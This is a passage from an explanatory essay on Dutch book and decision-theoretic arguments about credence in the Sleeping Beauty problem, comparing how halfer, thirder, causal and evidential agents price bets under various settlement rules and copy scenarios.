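In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock tried to settle the question with bets. On Sunday, a bookie offers Beauty an even bet of $15 on tails. At each waking, the bookie offers her an even bet of $10 on heads. If her credence in heads is 1/2 throughout, each bet looks fair to her, but together they lose $5 whichever way the coin lands:

| | Sunday bet | Monday bet | Tuesday bet | Total |
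|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$15 | +$10 | No bet | −$5 |
| Tails | +$15 | −$10 | −$10 | −$5 |

Now suppose Beauty bets on heads at a quotient of 1/3, so that she risks $10 only if she can win $20. The Sunday bet stays the same.

| | Sunday bet | Monday bet | Tuesday bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$15 | +$20 | No bet | +$5 |
| Tails | +$15 | −$10 | −$10 | −$5 |

The certain loss has gone, and changing the size of the bets won't bring it back. To see why, let r be her fair price at each waking for a $1 ticket on heads, and let the bookie sell her tickets with a stake of S. These bring her S(1 − r) after heads and cost her 2Sr after tails. The Sunday bet takes an amount from one total and adds it to the other, so the two totals always add up to

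S(1 − r) − 2Sr = S(1 − 3r)

If r is above 1/3, this sum is negative, and the bookie can choose a Sunday bet that splits the loss equally, so Beauty loses S(3r − 1)/2 either way. With r = 1/2 and S = $20, this loss is Hitchcock's $5. If r is below 1/3, the bookie takes the other side of every bet, so Beauty avoids a sure loss only when r = 1/3.

Hitchcock's bookie knows no more than Beauty. He sleeps and wakes when she does and takes the same drug, so he has to offer the same bet at every waking. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, shows what can go wrong without this condition. Suppose a thirder bets $15 on heads on Sunday, and on waking accepts a bet that costs her $20 after heads and pays her $10 after tails. If the bookie offers the waking bet only on Monday, she loses $5 either way. But if she knows his plan, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so her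 credence in heads rises to 1/2 and she refuses. If he instead offers the bet at every waking, she ends up $5 ahead after tails. He can guarantee a profit only by misleading her about when he will offer the bet.

### A bet that exists only if it loses

Bradley and Leitgeb accept Hitchcock's arithmetic and agree that Beauty should bet as if her credence in heads were 1/3, but they deny that this determines what her credence should be. Beauty is offered the Tuesday bet only if the coin landed tails, in which case a bet on heads is certain to lose. She should allow for this in her price, just as someone in the forgery case should refuse to bet on heads while remaining 50% confident of heads.

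Their closest parallel to Sleeping Beauty is a case called Hallucination. Someone tosses a fair coin, and you then seem to receive two offers to bet on heads at even odds, one after the other. If the coin landed tails, both offers are real. If it landed heads, one is real and you hallucinate the other, but you can't tell which is which. You have the same experiences either way, so your credence in heads stays at 1/2. Suppose a bet wins or loses an amount s. When you consider an offer, there are four equally likely possibilities:

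| Possibility | Credence | Result of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, first offer | 1/4 | −s |
| Tails, second offer | 1/4 | −s |
| Heads, real offer | 1/4 | +s |
| Heads, hallucinated offer | 1/4 | 0 |

The expected value of accepting is

¼(−s) + ¼(−s) + ¼s + ¼(0) = −s/4

You should therefore refuse even odds. For a $1 ticket on heads at price q, the expected value is ¼(1 − q) − ½q, which is zero when q is 1/3. Your fair price is therefore the same as Beauty's, although your credence in heads is 1/2.

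Bradley and Leitgeb turn Hallucination into Sleeping Beauty by replacing the hallucinated offer with a day on which Beauty is asleep, and by adding the drug so that a second offer tells her nothing. They think neither change affects what she should believe, but a thirder can object to the first. If you learned in Hallucination that the offer in front of you was real, you could cross out the last row of the table, and your credence in heads would fall to 1/3 by ordinary conditionalization. Beauty always knows that her offers are real, so a halfer has to explain why being awake isn't the same kind of evidence. One possible answer is that you might have found yourself with a hallucinated offer, but Beauty could never have found herself asleep.

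The two cases also differ in how the price arises. In Hallucination, 1/3 is your credence in heads conditional on the bet taking effect. A halfer in Beauty's position is sure that the bet will take effect, so her conditional credence is still 1/2. Her break-even quotient is 1/3 only because her willingness to buy leads to one purchase after heads and two after tails.

Yamada, in *Laying Sleeping Beauty to Rest*, defends separating price from credence with the reverse of the earlier bet, which doubled if the bettor lost. If you bet that a die will land even, and can double your bet after winning, the fair betting quotient is 2/3, but nobody would conclude that you are 2/3 confident of an even number.

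Yamada then moves closer to Beauty's situation, using a version of the problem due to Roger White. A device goes off once after an odd roll and twice after an even one. Each time, it has a chance c of producing an offer to bet on even, and you forget each bet after making it. If c is 1, this is Sleeping Beauty with dice. The fair price for a $1 ticket on even is 2/3 whatever c is, since you expect twice as many offers after an even roll. Yamada works out your credence from the chance of receiving at least one offer, which is c after an odd roll and 1 − (1 − c)² after an even roll. This makes your credence in even

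(2 − c)/(3 − c)

which is 1/2 when c is 1, 0.6 when c is 1/2, and close to 2/3 when c is tiny. On this calculation, the credence changes while the price stays the same. A thirder would say that the credence is always 2/3, because what you have learned is that you are receiving this offer, and not merely that you receive at least one. So the doubled bet is good evidence that prices and credences can differ, but White's device takes the argument back to the original disagreement about what Beauty learns.

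### A book with one bet on each day

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism of Hitchcock unconvincing. But they have serious worries of their own about his argument, and they propose a new Dutch book for 1/3 meant to avoid them. According to Briggs, this Dutch book works against anyone whose credence in heads is 2/3 after learning that it is Monday.

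An online essay, *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers*, gives an example of this kind. Beauty makes one bet on Sunday and another on Monday, after someone has told her what day it is:

| | Sunday bet | Monday bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$14 | +$11 | −$3 |
| Tails | +$16 | −$19 | −$3 |

On Sunday the bet is worth $1 to her, because heads and tails are equally likely. On Monday, Lewis's halfer has a credence of 2/3 in heads, so the second bet is also worth $1 to her:

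⅔ × $11 − ⅓ × $19 = $1

Beauty makes each bet exactly once, whichever way the coin lands. Bradley and Leitgeb's explanation of Hitchcock's Dutch book therefore doesn't apply here, and Lewis's halfer can't blame the loss on an extra bet after tails.

This is a strong argument against Lewis, but it doesn't establish a credence of 1/3. A thirder and a double halfer both have a credence of 1/2 in heads once they know it is Monday. The second bet is then worth −$4 to them, so they refuse it.

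The essay also gives a Dutch book against double halfers, this one without a Sunday bet. At each waking, Beauty can accept a bet that gains $10 after heads and loses $8 after tails. Once she learns it is Monday, she can also accept one that loses $11 after heads and gains $15 after tails. If she accepts every bet, she loses $1 whether the coin lands heads or tails. But the waking bet is attractive only if she ignores that she will make it twice after tails. If she counts both bets, its expected value is −$3 and she refuses it. Double halfers can therefore avoid the loss in the way Bradley and Leitgeb recommend.

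Yamada, who is a double halfer, also tries to explain why learning the day shouldn't change Beauty's mind. In the example, you are a prisoner who spends 50 weeks in Houston and 50 in Chicago, in an unknown order. In Houston your captors wake you once a week. In Chicago they wake you twice a week, first in prison No. 2 and later in prison No. 3, and drugs prevent you from keeping track. One day you wake up and learn that you aren't in No. 3. Yamada says this shouldn't make you more confident that you are in Houston, because every Chicago week includes time in No. 2, so you haven't ruled out any of the 50. This argument is convincing against Lewis, but a thirder can agree that your credence in Houston should now be 1/2, while holding that it was 1/3 before you learned anything.

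### Who should bet at one third

Briggs proves that anyone who bets at "thirder odds" is safe from a Dutch book, provided their credences about the coin and the rest of the world are coherent and they update them by conditionalizing. Take a bet that brings Beauty x after heads, and y at each waking after tails. If she bets at thirder odds, she accepts it when

½x + ½(2y) > 0

A thirder gets the 2 in this formula from her credences, because she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads and considers only the present bet's payoff. A halfer can get it from the payoffs. She thinks heads and tails are equally likely but counts y twice, because she expects to make the same choice at both wakings after tails. Briggs shows that CDT recommends the thirder's calculation and EDT the halfer's, so on Briggs's view the right credence depends on the right theory of choice.

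The factor of 2 for the two tails awakenings has to be counted exactly once. A halfer who leaves it out will pay 50 cents for a $1 ticket on heads, and Hitchcock's bookie can exploit her. A thirder who counts it twice will pay only 20 cents, and Briggs describes a Dutch book against her too. Yamada thinks thirders are committed to this lower price, because they believe tails is twice as likely as heads and know they have twice as much at stake if the coin landed tails. But a thirder who considers only the ticket she is buying now has no reason to count the one she buys at the other awakening.

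*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues instead that a halfer who leaves out the 2 should, if she follows CDT, accept Hitchcock's bets and lose her $5. On this view she isn't irrational to accept them, because refusing one bet can't make her refuse the other. If that is right, a guaranteed loss can't show that her credence is wrong.

### When the bookie settles the bet

Betting arguments for 1/3 assume that Beauty wins or loses money at each waking. Halpern also considers other rules. Suppose Beauty guesses "heads" or "tails" each time she wakes, and a correct guess is worth $1. If the researchers pay her at each waking, always guessing "tails" earns an average of $1, because the coin lands tails half the time and she then wins twice. Always guessing "heads" earns an average of 50 cents. If they pay her only once per experiment, and each correct guess after tails is worth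 50 cents, she averages 50 cents with either guess. Under Halpern's remaining rule, she bets at only one waking, and after tails an adversary chooses which one.

The next table gives the fair price of a $1 ticket on heads under these rules. The last row adds a rule for comparison, in which the researchers choose Monday or Tuesday at random beforehand and Beauty can bet only on that day, and only if she is awake.

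| Rule | Expected bets if heads | Expected bets if tails | Fair price for heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled at each waking | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Settled once per experiment | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Offered at only one waking | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Offered only on a randomly chosen day | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |

With 9,900 wakings, a $1 ticket on tails is worth 99 cents if the researchers settle it at each waking and one cent if they settle it once.

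Halpern builds a Dutch book against thirders by settling the waking bet only once per experiment. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands heads. At each waking, she agrees to pay $20 for a ticket worth $30 if it landed tails, knowing that she will pay and collect only once. If the coin lands heads, she gains $15 on the first ticket and loses $20 on the second. If it lands tails, she loses $15 on the first and gains $10 on the second, so she loses $5 overall in both cases.

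Halpern says the waking bet is fair to an agent whose credence in tails is 2/3. But a thirder can make the same kind of reply as Bradley and Leitgeb. If she treats each acceptance after tails as half of the bet, accepting is worth

⅓ × (−$20) + ⅔ × $5 = −$3.33

so she refuses. Her fair price for this ticket is half its stake, although her credence in tails is 2/3. Hitchcock's book and Halpern's therefore have the same weakness. Each exploits someone who quotes her credence as a price when the rules of settlement call for a different number.

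### Betting a fraction of one's wealth

These calculations assume that Beauty cares only about her expected winnings. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder*, argues that she should instead maximize the long-run growth rate of her wealth. In this version she can bet any fraction of her money at even odds, once on Sunday and again at each waking. Nobody tells her how much she has, since that might reveal whether she has already bet.

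Let a be the fraction of her money she bets on tails on Sunday, and b the fraction she bets on tails at each waking. To maximize her expected wealth, she should bet everything every time (a = b = 1). She then ends the experiment with nothing if the coin lands heads and eight times her original money if it lands tails, an average of four times. But if she keeps repeating the experiment, she will eventually lose everything.

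Over many repetitions, about half the tosses land heads. One experiment of each kind multiplies her wealth by

(1 − a)(1 − b) × (1 + a)(1 + b)²

The Sunday bets contribute (1 − a)(1 + a), which is highest when a is 0. The waking bets contribute (1 − b)(1 + b)², which is highest when b is 1/3. So she should bet nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on tails whenever she wakes. Her wealth then grows by about 9% per experiment.

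Abramowitz infers Beauty's credence from the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing how much to bet. Under this rule, someone who bets at even odds and has a credence of p in winning should bet a fraction 2p − 1 of their wealth to make it grow fastest. Betting nothing corresponds to a credence of 1/2 in tails, and betting 1/3 corresponds to a credence of 2/3. Beauty therefore seems to start with a credence of 1/2 and become a thirder when she wakes.

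Abramowitz also proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that increase her growth rate is safe from a Dutch book, while a halfer who does the same isn't. For example, with slightly rounded numbers, a halfer accepts a bet on Sunday that doubles her wealth after tails and leaves her with 66% of it after heads. At each waking, she accepts another that increases her wealth by 50% after heads and leaves her with 67% of it after tails. Both bets increase her growth rate by her credences. But after heads she has 0.66 × 1.5, or 99% of her original wealth, and after tails she has 2 × 0.67², or about 90%.

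This shows that 1/3 doesn't depend on Beauty being risk-neutral. It does depend on settlement at each waking, which is why (1 + b) is squared. If the researchers applied her waking bet only once per experiment, the waking bets would contribute (1 − b)(1 + b), and she should bet nothing. A halfer can also reach the best policy without changing her credence. If she takes both bets after tails into account, she maximizes

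½ log(1 − b) + ½ × 2 log(1 + b)

and bets a third of her wealth. The inference from her bets to a credence of 2/3 in tails therefore assumes that she considers each bet separately.

### What else could fix the credence

Someone who defines credences as betting prices has to choose one of these settlement rules. Specifying a single ticket isn't enough, because two of the rules in the table never give Beauty more than one bet and still lead to different prices. Someone who holds this definition could say that Beauty has both a per-waking credence and a per-experiment credence, just as Dana had one set of prices in dollars and another in yen. But then halfers and thirders would merely be answering different questions. Some people do think the original question is ambiguous in this way.

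Someone who separates credences from prices can hold that there is one right answer, but has to find it without relying on bets. Accuracy might seem a better guide. Briggs considers two ways to combine the squared errors of Beauty's credence in heads, x, across her wakings:

| Method | Expected error | Best credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the errors at all wakings | ½(1 − x)² + ½(2x²) | 1/3 |
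| Average the errors within each experiment | ½(1 − x)² + ½x² | 1/2 |

Measuring accuracy therefore raises the same question as settling a bet.

Another approach is to ask exactly what Beauty learns when she wakes. If she learns only that she wakes at least once, she was already certain of that, and her credence should stay at 1/2. This works less well if the wakings can look different. Suppose the researchers toss a separate coin before each waking to decide whether to put her in a red room or a blue one. She wakes in a red room. The chance of at least one red waking is 1/2 after heads and 3/4 after tails, so her credence in heads becomes

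(½ × ½)/(½ × ½ + ½ × ¾) = 0.4

A blue room would also lower her credence, even though she knew she would see one colour or the other and neither seems to have anything to do with the coin. With more possible details, such as the exact pattern of noises outside, her credence gets closer to 1/3. Briggs considers this sensitivity to irrelevant information a reason to prefer the thirder's rule. A halfer can avoid it by requiring all wakings to be exactly alike, but real wakings never are.

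Halfers can also appeal to the fact that the coin is fair. Normally, someone who knows the chance of an event should adopt it as their credence. Michael Titelbaum devised a variant that makes this harder for double halfers to say. The researchers also toss a coin on Tuesday, which affects nothing. When Beauty wakes, how confident should she be that today's coin lands heads? For a double halfer who thinks the two wakings after tails are equally likely, the answer is

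½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × ½ = 5/8

A thirder's credence that today's coin lands heads is ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × ½, or 1/2. Joel Pust accepts Titelbaum's result but denies that it is a special embarrassment for halfers. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, replies that thirders need not be embarrassed, whereas double halfers must hold that Beauty's evidence is "admissible", meaning that she can still base her credence on the known chance. Double halfers must then explain why she should match her credence to the chance for Monday's coin but not for today's.

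## How causal and evidential agents with copies price the same bet

Suppose a bookie offers Beauty a ticket each time she wakes, and the ticket pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Her fair price depends partly on whether she treats buying the ticket now as evidence that she also buys it at the other waking. A halfer who does and a thirder who doesn't will both pay up to 33 cents, while a thirder who does will pay no more than 20 cents.

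*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* compares this with a game for two clones, each of whom has a box. Opening your box pays better than leaving it shut, whatever your clone does. But if you both open your boxes, you can expect to lose $10, and if neither of you does, you lose nothing. CDT recommends opening your box because your choice has no effect on your clone's, while EDT recommends leaving it shut because opening it is strong evidence that your clone will open the other one. After tails, the Beauty who wakes on the other day is much like a clone.

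### Four prices for one ticket

Let x be Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes and q the price of the ticket, and suppose she cares equally about money from either waking. If she is a causal agent, she regards the other waking's purchase as something she can't affect, so it cancels when she compares buying with refusing. Buying is then worth

x(1 − q) − (1 − x)q = x − q

and her fair price is x. An evidential Beauty assumes that if she buys now, she also buys at the other waking after tails. She therefore expects to lose the price twice if the coin landed tails, and buying is worth

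x(1 − q) − 2(1 − x)q

which is zero when q = x/(2 − x). This gives four prices:

| | Credence in heads 1/2 | Credence in heads 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| EDT | 1/3 | 1/5 |

In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015), Conitzer credits Frank Arntzenius with pointing out in 2002 that an evidential Beauty would calculate this way.

Someone who sees Beauty pay up to 33 cents can't tell whether she is a causal thirder or an evidential halfer. If she pays up to 50 cents, Hitchcock's bookie can guarantee that she loses money, but the fault could lie in her credence or in her decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position and argues that CDT is unsuitable for the problem. A causal thirder would blame the credence instead. The sure loss counts against combining the halfer credence with CDT, but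 each side needs another argument to show which of the two is wrong.

The 20-cent price comes from counting the second tails waking twice. On Sunday, the odds of heads to tails are 1 to 1. A thirder doubles the weight of tails because it leads to two wakings, which makes the odds 1 to 2. If she is also an evidential agent, she doubles the loss after tails for the same reason, so she bets as if the odds were 1 to 4 and refuses the ticket at 25 cents. But if she always bought at that price, she would gain 75 cents after heads and lose 50 after tails, an average profit of 12.5 cents per experiment.

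### Games in which the payoffs add up

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a result that favours causal thirders over causal halfers in what he calls additive games. (De se beliefs are beliefs about oneself, such as what day it is now.) In an additive game, Beauty's acts don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows at later wakings, and each act adds its own amount to her total payoff, whatever she does at the other wakings. A causal thirder always maximises her ex ante expected payoff in such games, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't.

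To see why, take a set of wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. Let P(v) be the probability, before the experiment, of the coin result that leads to waking v, and let π(v, a) be what act a adds to her total at that waking. If she chooses a throughout the set, its contribution to her ex ante payoff is

Σ P(v)π(v, a)

A thirder's credence that she is in waking v is P(v)/K, where K is the sum of P(v) over the whole set. A causal thirder therefore maximises

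Σ [P(v)/K]π(v, a)

K is the same for every act, so both sums rank the acts in the same order. The earlier proof that the best planned price equals the posterior applies only when exactly one evidential state occurs. Conitzer's proof also covers agents who may be in the same state several times.

One of his examples uses the ordinary Sleeping Beauty experiment. At each waking, Beauty presses Left or Right. Left pays $3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays $2 if it landed tails. Always pressing Left is worth $1.50 ex ante, and always pressing Right is worth $2, because Right pays twice after tails. An anonymous reviewer suggested raising the payment for Left to $5, which makes Left worth $2.50 and so the better policy. The four kinds of agent choose as follows:

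| Agent | Left pays $3 (Right is best) | Left pays $5 (Left is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | Left | Left |
| Causal thirder | Right | Left |
| Evidential halfer | Right | Left |
| Evidential thirder | Right | Right |

The causal halfer never counts the extra tails waking, so she gets the $3 game wrong. In the $5 game, the evidential thirder values Left at ⅓ × $5, or $1.67, and Right at ⅔ × 2 × $2, or $2.67.

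Conitzer doesn't think this settles what Beauty should believe. A halfer can say that, once awake, she should maximise her expected payoff by her present credences and needn't care about the ex ante total. He also shows that earnings can be a very poor guide to credences when payoffs don't add up. In his game Three Awakenings there is no coin, and Beauty wakes on exactly three days without remembering the others. Her total payment depends on how often she presses Right:

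| Times she presses Right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $200 | $300 | $0 | $100 |

Suppose she is sure that she does the same thing on the other two days, whatever that is. If she presses Left on both, pressing Right now raises her payment from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on both, pressing Right now raises it from $0 to $100. A causal Beauty therefore presses Right every day and gets $100, although she would have got $200 by pressing Left every day. Her credences can't explain this, since everyone agrees that each day has a probability of 1/3.

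Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. After heads the game is the same, but after tails Beauty gets $100 each time she presses Left. With the correct credence of 99% in heads, a causal Beauty still presses Right and averages $99. If she mistakenly reverses the probabilities and is 99% confident of tails, she presses Left and averages $201, but these higher earnings don't show that the reversed credence is correct.

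*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) describes the problem more generally. If no causal thirder following a policy would want to change her act at any waking, the policy satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for maximising ex ante value, and the reverse also holds. Roughly, these conditions mean that no small change to the policy would improve it. In Three Awakenings, suppose Beauty can randomise and presses Right with probability p each day. Her average payment is

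200(1 − p)³ + 900p(1 − p)² + 100p³

The best value of p is about 0.15, which earns about $221. If a causal Beauty expects to follow that policy on the other days, she has no reason to depart from it today. The same is true if she expects to always press Right, so CDT permits the best policy but doesn't ensure that she follows it.

### A Dutch book against evidential agents

An evidential halfer chose correctly in both columns of the table above, and Briggs proved that such agents are safe from Dutch books. Conitzer points out that her proof assumes Beauty has the same information at every waking. He drops that assumption and constructs a Dutch book against evidential agents, whether halfers or thirders.

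In his version, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without remembering the other day. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A different coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, a bookie sells Beauty a ticket for $20 that pays $42 if the other coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a ticket for $24 that pays $33 if it landed "opposite". These are her results if she buys them all:

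| | "Grey" | "Opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought before the experiment | +$22 | −$20 |
| Tickets bought in white or black rooms | −$24 | +$9 + $9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

The ticket she buys before the experiment has an expected profit of $1. If she then wakes in a white room, three possibilities are equally likely: it is Monday and tomorrow's room will be grey, it is Monday and tomorrow's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and yesterday's room was black. Her credence in "opposite" is therefore 2/3. Halfers and thirders should agree on this, because she always wakes twice and never sees the same colour twice.

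A causal Beauty expects the $24 ticket to pay ⅔ × $33, or $22, so she refuses it. An evidential Beauty reasons that if she buys in the white room, she would also buy in a black one, since the two situations are symmetrical. Buying then seems to be worth

⅔ × $18 − ⅓ × $24 = $4

so she buys, and the bookie makes his $2. Her fair price is 80% of the stake, although she is only 2/3 confident of winning.

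Before the experiment, the policy of buying these tickets is worth −$3. In Conitzer's explanation, the evidential agent goes wrong when she sees a white room. Buying in a black room loses money only when a black room on Monday is followed by a grey one on Tuesday, and seeing a white room rules out that sequence. She therefore counts the gains she would make in black rooms but not the losses.

Beauty could avoid the trap by refusing to treat her choice in a white room as evidence of what she would do in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable. If a neurological examination had shown her that room colour has no influence on the part of her brain that makes decisions, it would be odd for her to think that her choice in one room was no evidence of her choice in the other.

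The loss doesn't depend on the drug either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account, one of whom wakes in white rooms and the other in black. They can't communicate, but neither forgets anything, and they still lose $2 on the same bets. He concedes that a joint loss is weaker evidence of irrationality than one person's loss. Still, the twins want the same thing, so they can't blame the loss on a conflict of interests.

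### Counting a calculator's answer twice

Evidential agents can have this problem with ordinary evidence, as in Paul Christiano's calculator case, which *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses. An agent initially thinks a mathematical statement, such as a claim about the properties of a large number, has a 50% chance of being true. Its calculator, which is right 99% of the time, outputs "true". What should the agent pay for a $1 ticket on the statement?

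The natural answer is 99 cents. But suppose the universe is so large that it contains N copies of the agent, all with calculators and all facing the same question. The agent is an evidential one that cares about the total its copies win. It updates on the calculator's answer and becomes 99% confident that the statement is true. It then considers the copies that saw the same answer and will therefore make the same decision. There are 0.99N of them if the statement is true, and 0.01N if it is false. Buying at price q seems to be worth

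0.99 × 0.99N(1 − q) − 0.01 × 0.01Nq

which is zero when

q = 0.9801/0.9802 ≈ 0.9999

Christiano considers a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. The agent expects to gain about 88 cents for each of the N copies. Before the calculators gave their answers, the policy of accepting was worth

½ × 0.99N × $1 − ½ × 0.01N × $1,000 = −$4.505N

The agent uses the calculator's reliability twice. Updating turns even odds into odds of 99 to 1, and counting the copies multiplies them by 99 again, to 9,801 to 1. The 20-cent price in Sleeping Beauty and the 80% price in the coloured rooms come from the same kind of squaring, but with a factor of 2, so the agent bets at odds of 4 to 1.

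The result depends on which copies the agent identifies with. Suppose the copies that saw "false" can also bet on their answer, and the agent assumes that they will if it bets on its own answer. Then 99% of the copies win and 1% lose, whether the statement is true or false. The fair price is therefore 99 cents, whether or not the agent updates. The agent arrives at 99.99 cents only if it counts the copies that saw the same answer and leaves out the others.

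Christiano would keep EDT and give up the update. He thinks an evidential agent with impartial values has to count everyone whose decision matches its own, since that follows from what it cares about. But he sees no good argument for giving EDT beliefs that the agent has already updated. The usual defences of updating, such as Dutch books, are about how to bet. If the agent starts from its prior of 1/2 and counts the copies that would see "true" in each case, its fair price is

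½ × 0.99 / (½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.01) = 0.99

On this view, the decision calculation produces the number 0.99 rather than starting from it. If "belief" means the odds at which an agent would bet, an evidential agent finds out what it believes by working out how to bet. This resembles de Finetti's definition, although Christiano reaches it from a theory of choice. Rees similarly suggests that, for agents who are unsure where they are in the world, betting odds play the role in rational action that philosophers usually assign to credences.

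### In defence of evidential agents that update

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts that an evidential thirder's bets can add up to a loss and denies that this makes her credence wrong. It discusses a Dutch book from Briggs. With round numbers, the bets are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$17 | −$14 |
| Waking bet, made each time | −$19 | +$6 + $6 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

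An evidential thirder values the waking bet at ⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × $12, or $1.67, so she takes it. As with Omega's request for $100, the essay recommends that she commit beforehand, if she can, to making only the Sunday bet, which is worth $1.50. If she can't, she has two separate reasons to accept on waking. She thinks that tails is more likely and that after tails her choice is matched by an identical one.

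In the discussion, a critic argues that you can count the extra tails waking in the probabilities or in the payoffs, but not in both. The critic compares this to making purple paint, where you can add the red before the blue or after it, but the result won't be purple if you do both. The author replies that thirders and evidential theorists aren't offering rival recipes for the same thing, since being a thirder is a view about what the world is like and EDT is a view about how to choose. That reply is fair if Beauty's aim isn't to have the best policy ex ante, which is what purple stands for in the comparison.

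The essay also argues that giving up the update wouldn't reliably produce good bets. Imagine ten people in cubicles. If a fair coin lands heads, one of them, selected at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails they all do. Everyone in a red jacket can accept a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Suppose you get a jacket, and you don't care about the others' winnings. If you don't update, your credence in heads is still 1/2, and the bet seems to be worth $2. But before the toss your own expected result from this policy is

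½ × 1/10 × $5 − ½ × $1 = −$0.25

Updating lowers your credence in heads to 1/11, so you refuse the bet. You need to update here because your stakes don't include the other people. If you included them all and assumed that they would choose as you do, updating as well would count them twice.

The credence that produces the best bets depends on how much an agent cares about its copies and how closely it thinks their choices match its own. The essay rejects pragmatism about beliefs for this reason. It quotes Joe Carlsmith, who finds it surprising that people would change their beliefs in order to bet a certain way when they could just bet that way.

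This defence does separate belief from price, but in the calculator case the agent would want to commit, before using the calculator, to paying no more than 99 cents. In a large enough universe, it would want a similar commitment before every measurement it might later bet on. It would still have its posteriors, but it would hardly ever want to act on them as EDT recommends.

A different objection concerns an agent that can make copies of itself. The agent has $10 and cares only about how much money a charity receives. It can donate the $10 or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. If it wins, it can make 1,000 copies of itself, each with the same evidence that the agent has now. A thirder's credence in a possibility rises with the number of observers who would have her evidence. Given the plan to buy and then copy, the agent's credence in winning is therefore

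(0.01 × 1,001)/(0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91

An evidential thirder expects the plan to bring the charity $91, so it prefers the plan to donating $10. But only one in a hundred agents that buy a ticket will win, so the average donation is $1.

The charity in this example gets the same $100 prize however many copies there are, so no one counts the prize twice. The agent chooses an act that makes winning seem likely to it but doesn't make winning more common. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* acknowledges that choices like this look strange, but compares them with older counterexamples to EDT that don't involve copies and whose results some evidential theorists already accept. That answer may satisfy a committed evidential theorist, but anyone else has good reason to doubt the combination, because it leads the agent to give up $9 of an expected $10 donation for better-looking odds.

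### Prices from how the copies' gains combine

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to derive Beauty's price without deciding what her credence is when she wakes. His theory uses the coin's probabilities before updating on being awake, the copies' preferences, and the fact that the copies will choose alike. In his example, each time Beauty wakes she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

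Suppose that all her money goes to a single cause, so gains at different wakings add up. Ex ante, buying at price x is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − (3/2)x

so she buys below 67p, as a causal thirder would. Now suppose that she regards the Beauties at the two wakings as different people and cares about their average gain. After tails the average is 1 − x, so buying is worth

½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x

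and she buys below 50p, as a causal halfer would. The coin and the wakings are the same in both cases.

An agent that averages can also include people who have nothing to do with the experiment. If she cares about n bystanders as well, the break-even price satisfies

2(1 − x)/(2 + n) = x/(1 + n)

which gives

x = 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n)

The price is 50p with no bystanders, 57p with one and 65p with ten, and it approaches 67p as their number grows. It changes because the bystanders dilute an average by different proportions after heads and after tails.

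Selfish agents are harder to handle because two of them can quote different prices, depending on whom each counts as herself. Armstrong considers a version in which one person, either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, is created if the coin lands heads, and both are created if it lands tails. They are identical except for their names. If Beauty cares only about the physical individual called Sleeping Beauty, she loses nothing when Snow White buys the bet after heads, so her price is 67p. If she identifies with whichever of them exists after heads, because they would be psychologically the same, her price is 50p.

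To connect these calculations with what an agent does after waking, Armstrong assumes that agents can commit themselves to future decisions. Where no earlier Beauty exists to make a commitment, he assumes her absence doesn't matter. For selfish agents, he also assumes that situations with the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs call for the same choices. He concedes that a causal theorist could object to this last assumption, because treating the decisions as joint seems to favour EDT from the start.

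He then extends the theory to agents who aren't identical by using "self-confirming linkings". A linking restricts the decisions two agents can jointly make, and it is self-confirming if their believing it makes it true. For identical agents, "We will both decide the same way" is self-confirming, but "We will decide in opposite ways" isn't, because agents who believed it would still reason alike and make the same choice. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do likewise, then maximises expected utility given the linking. Armstrong says this part isn't a claim about what agents ought to do, partly because agents who differ may have to negotiate how to divide their gains.

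### Working back from a price to a credence

An observer who wants Beauty's credence has to know how she treats her other waking. Let c be the amount by which buying a ticket now raises her estimate of the chance that she buys one at the other tails waking. Let k be the weight she gives to money won or lost at that waking, compared with money now. Her fair price for a $1 ticket on heads is then

q = x / (x + (1 − x)(1 + ck))

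For a causal agent, c is zero in this formula because CDT ignores the correlation. Someone who pays 33 cents might have a credence of 1/3 and ck = 0, a credence of 0.4 and ck = 1/3, or a credence of 1/2 and ck = 1. This uncertainty about the credence is separate from the problem Dana and Yuki raised, since it remains even if the observer knows exactly what money is worth to Beauty in every state.

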